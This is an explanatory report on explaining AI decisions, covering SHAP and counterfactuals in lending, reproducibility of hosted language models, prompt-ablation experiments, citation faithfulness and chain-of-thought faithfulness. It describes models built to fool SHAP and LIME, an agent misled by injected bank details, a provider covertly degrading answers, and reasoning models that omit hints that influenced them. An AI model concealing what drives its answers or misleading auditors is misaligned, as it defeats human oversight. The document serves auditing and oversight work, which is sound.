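For the invented applicant, the search finds two single-fact changes, either of which would turn the refusal into an approval. Without the missed payment the risk would be 0.16, and with an adequate income it would be 0.22.

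This method needs the least from a hosted model, only an approval or refusal for each changed application. If the service returns only a score, the lender has to add its own cut-off. Anyone with access to the same version of the model can check the answer with a single query, which isn't possible for a Shapley value. Searching for the answer takes most of the work, because the number of combinations grows very quickly when many facts may change together.

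### Why two correct explanations lead to different advice

The missed payment has the largest Shapley value. An adviser who reads Shapley values as effects might subtract low income's share from the score, get 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, and wrongly tell the applicant that a higher income would not be enough. With a higher income, the model's score for this applicant is actually 0.22. The share of 0.12 is the average of what low income adds without a missed payment (0.06) and with one (0.18), and this applicant has a missed payment, so the 0.18 applies.

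Both explanations are still correct. The Shapley values divide the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline among the model's inputs, while the counterfactuals show the results of particular changes. The Shapley values highlight a missed payment that the applicant cannot undo, and the counterfactual shows that a higher income, which the applicant may be able to achieve, would be enough to change the outcome.

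The lender's cut-off affects which changes would reverse the refusal, but not the Shapley values. At a cut-off of 0.20, only removing the missed payment would reverse it, and at 0.15 neither change alone would be enough. The Shapley values would stay at 0.12 and 0.18 in both cases, because they explain the score, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

The baseline, on the other hand, matters a great deal to the Shapley values. The same applicant and model give different shares depending on the comparison:

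| Applicant compared with | Baseline risk | Share of low income | Share of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with neither problem | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| People with a low income only | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 |
| An equal mix of those two groups | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| People with a missed payment only | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |

Low income accounts for none of the gap in the second row, because everyone in that comparison group also has a low income. In the last row it accounts for the entire gap. A lender could plausibly use that last comparison, because people with a risk of 0.22 are the ones this lender only just accepts, and US rules let lenders pick reasons by comparing a refused applicant with those who just passed. A lender that can choose the comparison group after seeing the results can therefore also choose the main reason.

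### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often run into this. Almost all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead counted it as disagreement when methods gave different top inputs, put them in a different order, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the score.

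Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables, one of German credit applications and one of records from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on the seven COMPAS inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which has 20 inputs, and was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression. But on images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

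Some disagreement is legitimate because methods measure different things, such as the effect of a tiny change or the distance from an average applicant. But this justifies the disagreement only if people choose the method to suit their question, and Krishna and colleagues found little sign that they do. In an online study, they showed people who work with machine learning pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses about resolving such conflicts, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An organisation can avoid this by settling on the method, settings and comparison group before it sees any results.

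### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more basic limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the score and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to an input along a path from the baseline to the case.

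An attribution doesn't show how the prediction would change if an input changed. Suppose a model's only input is the loan amount, the average predicted risk is 0.10, and an applicant who asks for 10,000 euros gets 0.20. The attribution to the loan amount must be the full difference, 0.10. But asking for 9,000 euros might lower the predicted risk to 0.17 in one such model and raise it to 0.22 in another. The attribution is the same in both, so the applicant can't use it to decide whether to ask for less.

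The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, provided they are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. Any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near a case does no better than random guessing in the worst case. Its sensitivity (how reliably it detects a behaviour that is present) and specificity (how reliably it rules out one that is absent) then add up to no more than 1.

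Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, including one of credit approvals. For 20 cases per dataset, they used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. They then checked the predictions by varying the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables but failed in many cases, and nothing showed in advance which method would work.

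Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that it was defined to divide up the gap between a score and a baseline, which it does correctly, and not to predict what happens when an input changes. The theorem also does not cover simple models, since all these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and the experiments on tables used small neural networks, not the boosted decision trees that many lenders prefer. These points support using SHAP to describe a score, but they do not justify the common practice of telling someone what to change based on their largest SHAP value.

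Bilodeau and colleagues recommend directly testing how the model's output responds to changes in its inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with more than 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, whether 5 percent changes in ten inputs move the output by more than 1 percent. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs examined together. For one or two inputs, the direct test often takes less computation than the attribution.

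### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Even a correct ranking of a model's inputs may change when the model is retrained. Income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the ratio. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every input without ties. If two good models rely on the inputs in opposite orders, the ranking must change between them, misdescribe one of them or declare a tie.

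One study found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values. Averaging reduced reversals to below 1 percent, and it shows interchangeable inputs as tied.

The result concerns only global rankings, which average the size of each input's share over many cases. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP calculates the right values for each individual model. A refused applicant is owed reasons based on the model the lender actually used, and an average over 25 models also reflects 24 that the lender didn't use. Averaging makes more sense for a validator who wants to know which inputs matter in the data generally. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot retrain it, but should expect the main reasons to shift after an update. This is another argument for calculating each explanation when the decision is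 made.

### Models built to fool SHAP and LIME

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested what a dishonest provider could do by building models that decided real cases entirely by race on two crime-related datasets and entirely by gender on a set of German loan applications. LIME and SHAP send a model artificial cases that often look unlike real ones, so the models could score those cases without using race or gender. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases.

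Later papers have tried to repair the methods. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, presents a defence against this kind of attack. More simply, an auditor should examine the model's decision records as well as the attributions, and test the model with real past applications, because the attack changes the explanation but leaves those records unchanged. Comparing approval rates for men and women would easily reveal a model that decides loans purely by gender, though a subtler bias would be harder to find this way. A clean SHAP chart from a supplier with a reason to hide discrimination is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

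### Turning shares into reasons for an applicant

A lender that has to give an applicant specific reasons must convert the attributions from decimals into words. It first adds together the attributions of columns that describe the same fact. Home ownership, for example, often enters a model as several yes-or-no columns, and *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined four of them in this way. The lender then drops the facts that lowered the risk, sorts the rest by the size of their attributions, keeps up to four, and replaces each with wording that its lawyers have approved. With the first baseline in the table above, the invented applicant would read that the main reasons were a missed payment and insufficient income, in that order.

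If a score adds up points, the SHAP value of each factor is the applicant's points for that factor minus the background group's average. When that group is all applicants, this is the same shortfall that US lenders have long used to select reasons from a points table. SHAP extends the calculation to models in which factors interact.

The conversion can produce misleading reasons even from accurate attributions. Pratama and Tseng trained their system on 32,581 loan applications, and one of its most important inputs was a loan grade that already reflected the interest rate and the applicant's credit history. The record of an earlier default ranked 16th of 17 inputs, although it was a leading factor in a simpler model trained on the same data. A letter based on these attributions would cite the grade and leave out the default that helped to cause it. A lender that buys a grade or score therefore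 needs to find out what went into it. Listing only the largest inputs also loses information, since the top four accounted for only 72 percent of the total attribution on average.

A reason produced this way is also difficult for an applicant to dispute. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that challenging a SHAP or LIME explanation means challenging an approximation of the model.

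### When a language model writes the explanation

Fixed wording is dull and gives little detail about the individual case, so some organisations now have a language model write the explanation from the attributions. Three studies from 2026 suggest the risk depends heavily on how much the language model has to add.

Geng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on 39,239 consumer loans with 24 inputs, then used 500 test loans to compare OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When given the correct ranking of inputs and asked to copy it, the language models made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, changing "past 2 years" to "past 2 months". They can therefore copy a list, but the task did not require them to write prose or state whether an input raised or lowered the risk.

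When the prompt contained only the borrower's data and the predicted risk, the language models had to guess which four inputs mattered most. On average, they got between 6 and 23 percent right, depending on the models, compared with about 17 percent for picking four of the 24 inputs at random. With two worked examples, they got between 18 and 52 percent right. Some of the mismatch may come from how the reference rankings were calculated, because the ranking for logistic regression multiplied each weight by the input's value without subtracting an average, and another baseline would have given a different top four. Newer language models may guess better, but the main difficulty is missing information. Two scoring models can give a borrower the same risk for different reasons, and the borrower's data does not show which one the lender used. To identify the reasons, a language model would have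 to query the scoring model or receive its attributions.

Pratama and Tseng used a language model to turn attributions into prose. They combined SHAP and LIME values and gave the four largest, with their directions, to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. In the case they checked, an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the predicted default risk was 94 percent. Phi-2 named four factors. It wrote that three of them, the applicant's age, income and loan purpose, raised the risk, but according to the attributions all three lowered it. It did not mention the size of the loan, which was by far the largest influence.

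This is one chosen case, so it gives no error rate, and the system used an old and very small language model. Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable attributions, noting that income raised the risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. This is weaker evidence of instability than it seems, because when the baseline is an average applicant, incomes above and below the average should move the risk in opposite directions. Their other finding is a more serious problem for the design. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three, so averaging the two produced an order that matched neither method's ranking.

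The third study, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a bank that uses such a system. OCBC in Singapore looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. A boosted-tree model scores customers on 280 inputs, TreeSHAP finds the ten largest contributions to each score, and a language model on the bank's own hardware summarizes them for the analyst who reviews the alert. Evaluators rated three language models on 20 alerts. The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while the weakest model scored 2.55. All three sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten.

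Analysts confirmed 61 percent of alerts as real mules under the old rules and 89 percent under the new scoring model, but this increase is not evidence that the summaries were accurate or useful. Analysts did say that the summaries made alerts quicker to assess. However, all 20 alerts in the accuracy test were confirmed mules, so the test did not show whether a summary would help an analyst recognise a false alarm or make it more convincing.

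The software can easily catch many of these errors because it already has the correct attributions. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that every factor in the text was among those supplied, that each direction matches, and that the largest factor appears. These checks would have blocked their faulty example but would miss a tenfold exaggeration. The software should therefore also compare any numbers. If a text fails, the lender can send the fixed wording instead.

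## Explaining a language model's answer from its inputs and outputs

An organisation that cannot see inside a language model can investigate an answer much as it would a credit score, by changing the input and running the model again. This is harder with a language model because the input may be thousands of words long and the same input can produce different answers. The investigator needs an exact record of what the model received, and enough reruns to distinguish the effect of a change from random variation.

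### What to save when the model answers

Suppose an employer uses a hosted model to read CVs and recommend interview or rejection, and a rejected candidate complains six months later. To find out what influenced the recommendation, the employer needs the records below. Some of them go beyond the AI Act's general logging duty.

| Record | What to save | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Every message in order, including the deployer's standing instructions and earlier turns | Small differences in wording or layout can change the answer |
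| Retrieved documents | The exact passages and their order | The document store may have changed |
| Tool calls | Each request, its result and the time | A live tool may return something else on a rerun |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, length limit and reasoning effort | They affect how the software picks tokens and how long the model works |
| Model version | The name requested, the name returned, the service address and the time | One name can refer to different models over time |
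| Output | The raw answer, any written reasoning and the text the user saw | A filter may have altered the answer after the model produced it |

The appendix of *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) contains a compact example of such a record. For each of five hosted services, it lists the model name requested and the one returned, the address, the time and any extra settings. It marks default settings as unknown if the provider does not disclose them, which is better than guessing.

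The layout of a prompt can affect the answer, so it deserves as much care as the wording. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked a Google model to name the best music album for a Nigerian user. The answers varied when the nationality came in a separate, earlier message, but all 300 runs named the same album when the nationality and the question were in one message. An investigator who pastes a saved conversation into a single message may therefore be testing a quite different input from the one the model originally received.

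### Why the same request can produce a different answer

Random sampling is the most obvious cause of the variation. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable token every time, which should remove the variation but often doesn't. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, describes a test in which 1,000 runs of one open-weight model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

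Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the main cause is server load. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this noise hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8, so answers are hardest to reproduce when the model does not strongly favor one token.

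An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can remove this noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that keeps the order of additions fixed, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. The software also accepts a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeat.

Customers of hosted models have weaker tools. OpenAI documents a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", which identifies the weights and server configuration behind an answer. If the seed, settings and fingerprint match, the outputs should be mostly identical. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is still not uncommon. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI is phasing out the seed setting and that its newer interface lacks it, so a deployer should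 check that the setting is still supported before relying on it.

A setting in the log, such as "temperature 0", may also have had no effect, because the log may only record what the deployer asked for. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, notes that many reasoning models do not support a temperature setting. OpenAI's own service returns an error when a request sets the temperature of such a model, but the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, an intermediary. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it.

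The model can also change. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023. Some model names are aliases that the provider can point to another version. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". The deployer should therefore use the full version name in requests and save it.

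Even if a model's full version name stays the same, the provider may change the system around it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that a classifier would detect people using the model for frontier AI development and that the service would give them worse answers without telling them. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic reversed this after public criticism and now visibly sends such requests to another model. Forethought points out that a provider could make similar changes without disclosing them, and could limit them to a small group of users.

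Providers eventually retire old versions, and outsiders can then no longer rerun them. An employer that expects complaints should test important cases while the version is still available, or use an open-weight model that it can keep.

### Proving which model produced an answer

Customers usually have to trust the provider about which model answered. Provable inference, also called verifiable inference, aims to give them evidence. One approach is to recalculate the answer, as in *DiFR* (2025). A verifier uses its own trusted copy of the model to score each token the provider returned, then tests whether the discrepancies are larger than normal numerical noise would cause. This doesn't help customers of closed models, who have no copy.

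*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses cryptography to get around this. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal, to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. For each answer, it can then prove that it holds a calculation that matches the commitment and produces that answer, without revealing the weights or prompts. Producing one proof took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Under the default check, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

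Providers have started building simpler versions for themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have caught one rare and harmless fault.

Without the provider's cooperation, customers can do little to check which model a service is running. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, found only one suitable method they can use alone, which is to send the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the weights, then compare the two sets of answers statistically. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting the alterations tried. For a closed model,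 customers can only compare the service with its own earlier answers, which may reveal that something changed but not whether the original model was the advertised one.

An investigator who knows which version of a model gave an answer can rerun that same version. To find out why it gave that answer, the investigator still has to experiment with the prompt.

### Changing the prompt and counting the answers

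The basic experiment compares two versions of a saved prompt that differ in one respect:

1. Choose the part to test and the outcome to count, such as whether a mention of a career break makes rejection more likely.
2. Make a second version without that part. Deleting text also shortens the prompt, so a third version with neutral text of similar length is a useful control.
3. Run every version many times, each time in a new session. Alternate between versions on the same day, so that an update or a busy server does not affect only one of them. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) took a similar precaution by running paired comparisons on the same day.
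4. Classify each answer by a rule written in advance, then compare the rates.

Suppose the employer runs the rejected candidate's CV 200 times with the phrase "two-year career break" and 200 times without it. The model recommends rejection in 124 runs with the phrase (62 percent) and 82 runs without it (41 percent). The difference is 21 percentage points, and its approximate 95 percent interval is

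(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = 0.21 ± 0.096

or about 11 to 31 points. The phrase almost certainly makes rejection more likely for this CV, though the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

The employer would have learned almost nothing from one run of each version. If the true rejection rates are 62 percent with the phrase and 41 percent without it, the two runs give the same recommendation 48 percent of the time, which makes the phrase look irrelevant. In another 16 percent of cases, the model rejects only the CV without the phrase, which wrongly suggests that the phrase helps the candidate. In the remaining 37 percent, it rejects only the CV with the phrase. Even that result is weak evidence that the phrase matters, because it would occur 25 percent of the time if the phrase had no effect and the model rejected the CV about half the time.

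More runs narrow the interval, but only slowly. With the same two rejection rates, the results would be:

| Runs of each version | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|
| 20 | −9 to 51 |
| 50 | 2 to 40 |
| 200 | 11 to 31 |
| 800 | 16 to 26 |

The 400 runs need not cost much. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 3,000-token prompt with a 300-token answer would cost $0.009 per run, or $3.60 in total. Testing every phrase in the CV costs more and can produce false positives. If the employer tests 20 phrases that have no effect, on average one will still appear to have an effect at the 95 percent confidence level. The employer should therefore confirm any striking result with fresh runs.

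The experiment also doesn't establish that the phrase caused the original recommendation. The model rejected the CV in 41 percent of runs without the phrase. If the phrase never prevents a rejection, it causes about a third of the rejections in runs that include it (21 of every 62). The employer can tell the candidate that the phrase raised the chance of rejection, but not that he would have got an interview without it.

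Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, propose using this kind of experiment to manage a language model's risks. Their procedure runs a task many times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates each group's share. It then changes the prompt and measures how far the shares move. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. In the CV example it is (0.21 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.21.

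If the organisation can identify bad answers, it can add up the shares of runs that produce them, or multiply each share by the answer's cost to get an expected loss. It can also measure a safeguard's effect by comparing the share of bad answers before and after. In one test, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* as the best album in 82 percent of runs, but in only 4 percent after the user said they disliked it. If naming that album were harmful, the user's statement would have prevented about 95 percent of the harm. Repeating the runs later would show whether a provider's update had changed the model's behaviour.

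Their other example is closer to ordinary risk management. A borrower earns 60,000 euros, pays 24,000 euros a year on debts and has missed no payments. The rules in the prompt make this a medium risk, because debt payments are 40 percent of income. In 100 runs per wording, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes answered "high", and how often depended strongly on the wording of the question. Asking the model to review the ratio did not fix this. With one wording, some answers began with "high" but later changed to "medium". These answers were wrong if scored by their first label, but every answer to that wording was correct when scored by its full text. The rule for classifying answers can therefore affect the measured risk as much as the model does.

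The proposal suits hosted models because it needs only their answers, and it gives risk managers a probability of failure, which a single explanation cannot provide. But Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested one small model on two simple tasks and give no cost figures. Rare failures are also hard to find this way. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino increased one test from 50 to 300 runs, the number of different albums rose from 7 to 11. If none of 200 runs produces a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

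### Finding which passages in the prompt mattered

Removing retrieved passages one at a time to see which affect a chatbot's answer can miss important ones. If two passages give the same wrong delivery date, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear irrelevant.

ContextCite deals with this by removing passages in random combinations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe these steps:

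1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences, and select the statement to explain.
2. Randomly remove about half of the parts, and repeat this to create many shortened contexts.
3. For each one, calculate the probability p that the model would produce the original statement.
4. Convert each probability to ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a weighted sum that predicts this number from which parts were present. The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero.
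5. Use the weights as the parts' scores.

ContextCite is close to LIME, but its inputs are the presence or absence of each sentence in the context. It needs few runs because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 shortened contexts were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In tests on two small open-weight models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing sentences one at a time and reading the model's attention weights. It was especially good at finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document, and ranked the injected text as the most influential part in more than 95 percent of cases.

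Step 3 is difficult with a hosted model because it requires the probability of an existing text, and many services return probabilities only for text they have just generated, or return none at all. The investigator could instead count how often the answer recurs, but 50 runs for each of 32 contexts is 1,600 runs.

Later research found a deeper problem: a passage's attribution score can depend on what the model already knows. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested ContextCite and three newer or faster methods on three open-weight models. They trained each model further on a set of cybersecurity texts, then compared how the methods ranked passages before and after. The two rankings agreed only weakly, at between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. With ContextCite and two of the other methods, passages tended to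 get lower attribution scores after the training, because removing a passage affects the answer less when the model already knows what it contains.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell whether a passage contained something the model had already learned. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model would have given the same correct answer without it.

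Whether this is a failure depends on what the score is for. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to find the passages that caused a statement, so a passage should score low if the model would have made the statement without it. Trinh and colleagues want a passage that supports a correct answer to keep a high score even when the model already knows the fact. A deployer investigating a wrong answer needs to know which passages caused it, but one deciding which documents to keep as evidence for an answer should not discard a passage just because its score is low.

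### Whether citations show what the model used

Many chatbots cite sources that support their answers but may not have influenced them, and users can easily mistake these citations for an explanation of where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) distinguishes between supporting a statement and influencing it. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" and then cite any retrieved document that agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer did not depend on the document.

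Some systems are designed to add citations after the model has finished its answer. In *MegaMem* (2026), a separate component selects the supporting documents. Removing that component left answer quality unchanged but raised the average number of documents listed from 2.31 to 5. Such citations help a reader check a statement but do not show how the model arrived at it.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measured how easily a model's citations move to the wrong passage. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model at first correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the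 change, it gave the same answer but cited a passage describing the plot of a Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Adding words to a passage moved citations to it for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9 percent on a set with other web pages. No citations moved without the added words. Three versions of the model that other developers had trained to search for correct answers did no better overall, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The study used only free computing services.

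Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the copied words are in the altered passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this happened. The rates therefore measure how easily copied wording can get a passage cited, not how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

A deployer that controls the retrieved passages can run the same test on a hosted model. It would also need to rerun the unaltered prompt many times, because citations on a hosted service may change by chance from run to run.

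### Rerunning an agent from a chosen step

An agent may take a harmful action after a long series of messages and tool calls. To find where the agent went wrong, an investigator can restore the record up to one step, let the agent continue from there many times, and repeat this from later steps. If the rate of harm rises sharply between two restart points, what happened between them made the harm more likely.

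Suppose an agent that pays invoices has sent money to the wrong account. With invented figures, 50 reruns from each point might give:

| Agent restarts after | Runs that end in the wrong payment |
|---|---|
| Reading its task | 1 of 50 |
| Searching the mailbox | 2 of 50 |
| Opening an email with new bank details | 31 of 50 |
| Checking the supplier's record | 33 of 50 |

The email is the most likely cause. The investigator can test this by restoring the run to that step, replacing the new bank details with the old ones and running the agent another 50 times. If the agent then almost never makes the wrong payment, the bank details were a cause. The table also suggests that the check of the supplier's record failed as a safeguard, since it did not lower the rate of wrong payments.

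These reruns need simulated tools because, with real ones, the agent might make another 67 wrong payments. The simulated tools must return what the real tools returned at the time, so the log needs to include the result of each call as well as the request. If the provider hides the model's written reasoning and offers no way to restore it, the restarted agent lacks reasoning that shaped the original run and may behave differently as a result.

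### Tracing an answer to training data

When nothing in the prompt accounts for an answer, the investigator may want to know which training documents do. The simpler approach is to search the training data for text that matches the answer. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds long passages of it that appear word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds because the institute indexed the data in advance. A match shows that the text was available to the model during training, but not that the matching document caused the answer. The tool also misses documents that taught the model the same fact in other words.

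Influence functions try to estimate the causal effect. They ask how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. For a document z, the estimate is

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's training error on z. ∇ means the direction and rate of change as the weights change, and H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. The formula estimates how extra emphasis on z would shift the weights and how that shift would affect the answer. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Checking such an estimate directly would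 require retraining the model, which is rarely affordable at that size.

Matching requires the training data, and influence functions require the weights as well. Outsiders can get both for fully open models such as OLMo. Most open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are released without their training data, and for closed models only the provider can use either method. A customer can sometimes show that a hosted model has memorised a text by getting the model to reproduce it, which matters if the text contains personal data. But the customer cannot find out which copy of the text the model learned from.

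### What input effects leave unexplained

Measuring an input's effect, even precisely, does not explain why the input has that effect. The career break might lower the model's estimate of the candidate's recent experience, or the model might have learned to count such breaks against candidates regardless of experience. The employer can narrow this down by adding recent training to the CV, or by replacing the break with two years in an unrelated job. Each test rules out some explanations, but several processes inside the model could still produce the same answers.

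The effect may also depend on the rest of the prompt. The 21-point difference applies to one CV and one job, and the same phrase might make no difference for a candidate with stronger qualifications. To make a claim about candidates in general, the employer has to repeat the experiment on a representative sample of CVs. The employer also can't test the effect of any hidden instructions the provider adds, because it can't see or remove them.

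Removing text from the prompt does not remove what the model learned in training. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that checking outputs alone does not reliably verify that retrieved text governed an answer. They compare the model's internal activity with and without the retrieved text, and find traces of earlier exposure in training that do not show in the outputs. Their method requires access to the model's internals, and still cannot certify which source the model used for a particular answer.

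## Using the model's own account of its reasoning

Changing a passage in a prompt and counting how often the answer changes can show that the passage mattered, but usually not why. A language model can generate a written reason that anyone can read, at almost no cost. How much to trust that reason depends partly on which text it comes from, because people use "the model's reasoning" to refer to three different texts.

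Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to sort claims, and the model refers a claim for a stolen bicycle to the fraud team. Before answering, the model writes several hundred words of reasoning. The provider withholds that text and sends the insurer a summary, which a second model usually writes. When a claims handler later asks why the model referred the claim, the model writes an explanation in a new inference.

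Only the written reasoning could have influenced the answer, because only the reasoning came before it. A summary may leave out or reword parts of the reasoning, so if it doesn't mention the claimant's postcode, the insurer cannot tell whether the postcode was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary. An explanation requested afterwards has the weakest link to the decision. The model writes it from the text of the conversation, often without the original reasoning, and can produce a sensible justification for a referral whatever caused it.

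### What customers can see

OpenAI gives customers of its hosted models summaries of the reasoning and withholds the raw text. Anthropic and Google also moved to summaries in 2025. Summaries can also be missing. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received no summary for up to 80 percent of the reasoning in long simulated hacking tasks. By contrast, an organisation that runs an open-weight reasoning model on its own machines sees everything the model writes.

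Providers show raw reasoning to selected outside testers, but only for short periods. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and its reasoning for ten business days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to GPT-6 Astra and its reasoning for two business days. Apollo could compare Astra's behaviour with that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could not compare how often each model wrote about being tested.

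Almost all of the research below concerns raw reasoning, so a good result does not apply to summaries of that reasoning. A deployer that expects to need the raw text in an investigation has to negotiate access to it before signing the contract.

### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

In the best-known test, published in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and another was the answer embedded in the question's metadata. When a hint made a model switch to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both rates were lower on harder questions.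 Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity did not cause the omissions.

With rates like these, silence is weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a hint influenced an answer, and then finds no mention of it in Claude's reasoning. If the reasoning never mentions a hint that had no influence, the chance falls only to

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

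If the reasoning mentioned 90 percent of influential hints, the same silence would lower the chance to 9 percent.

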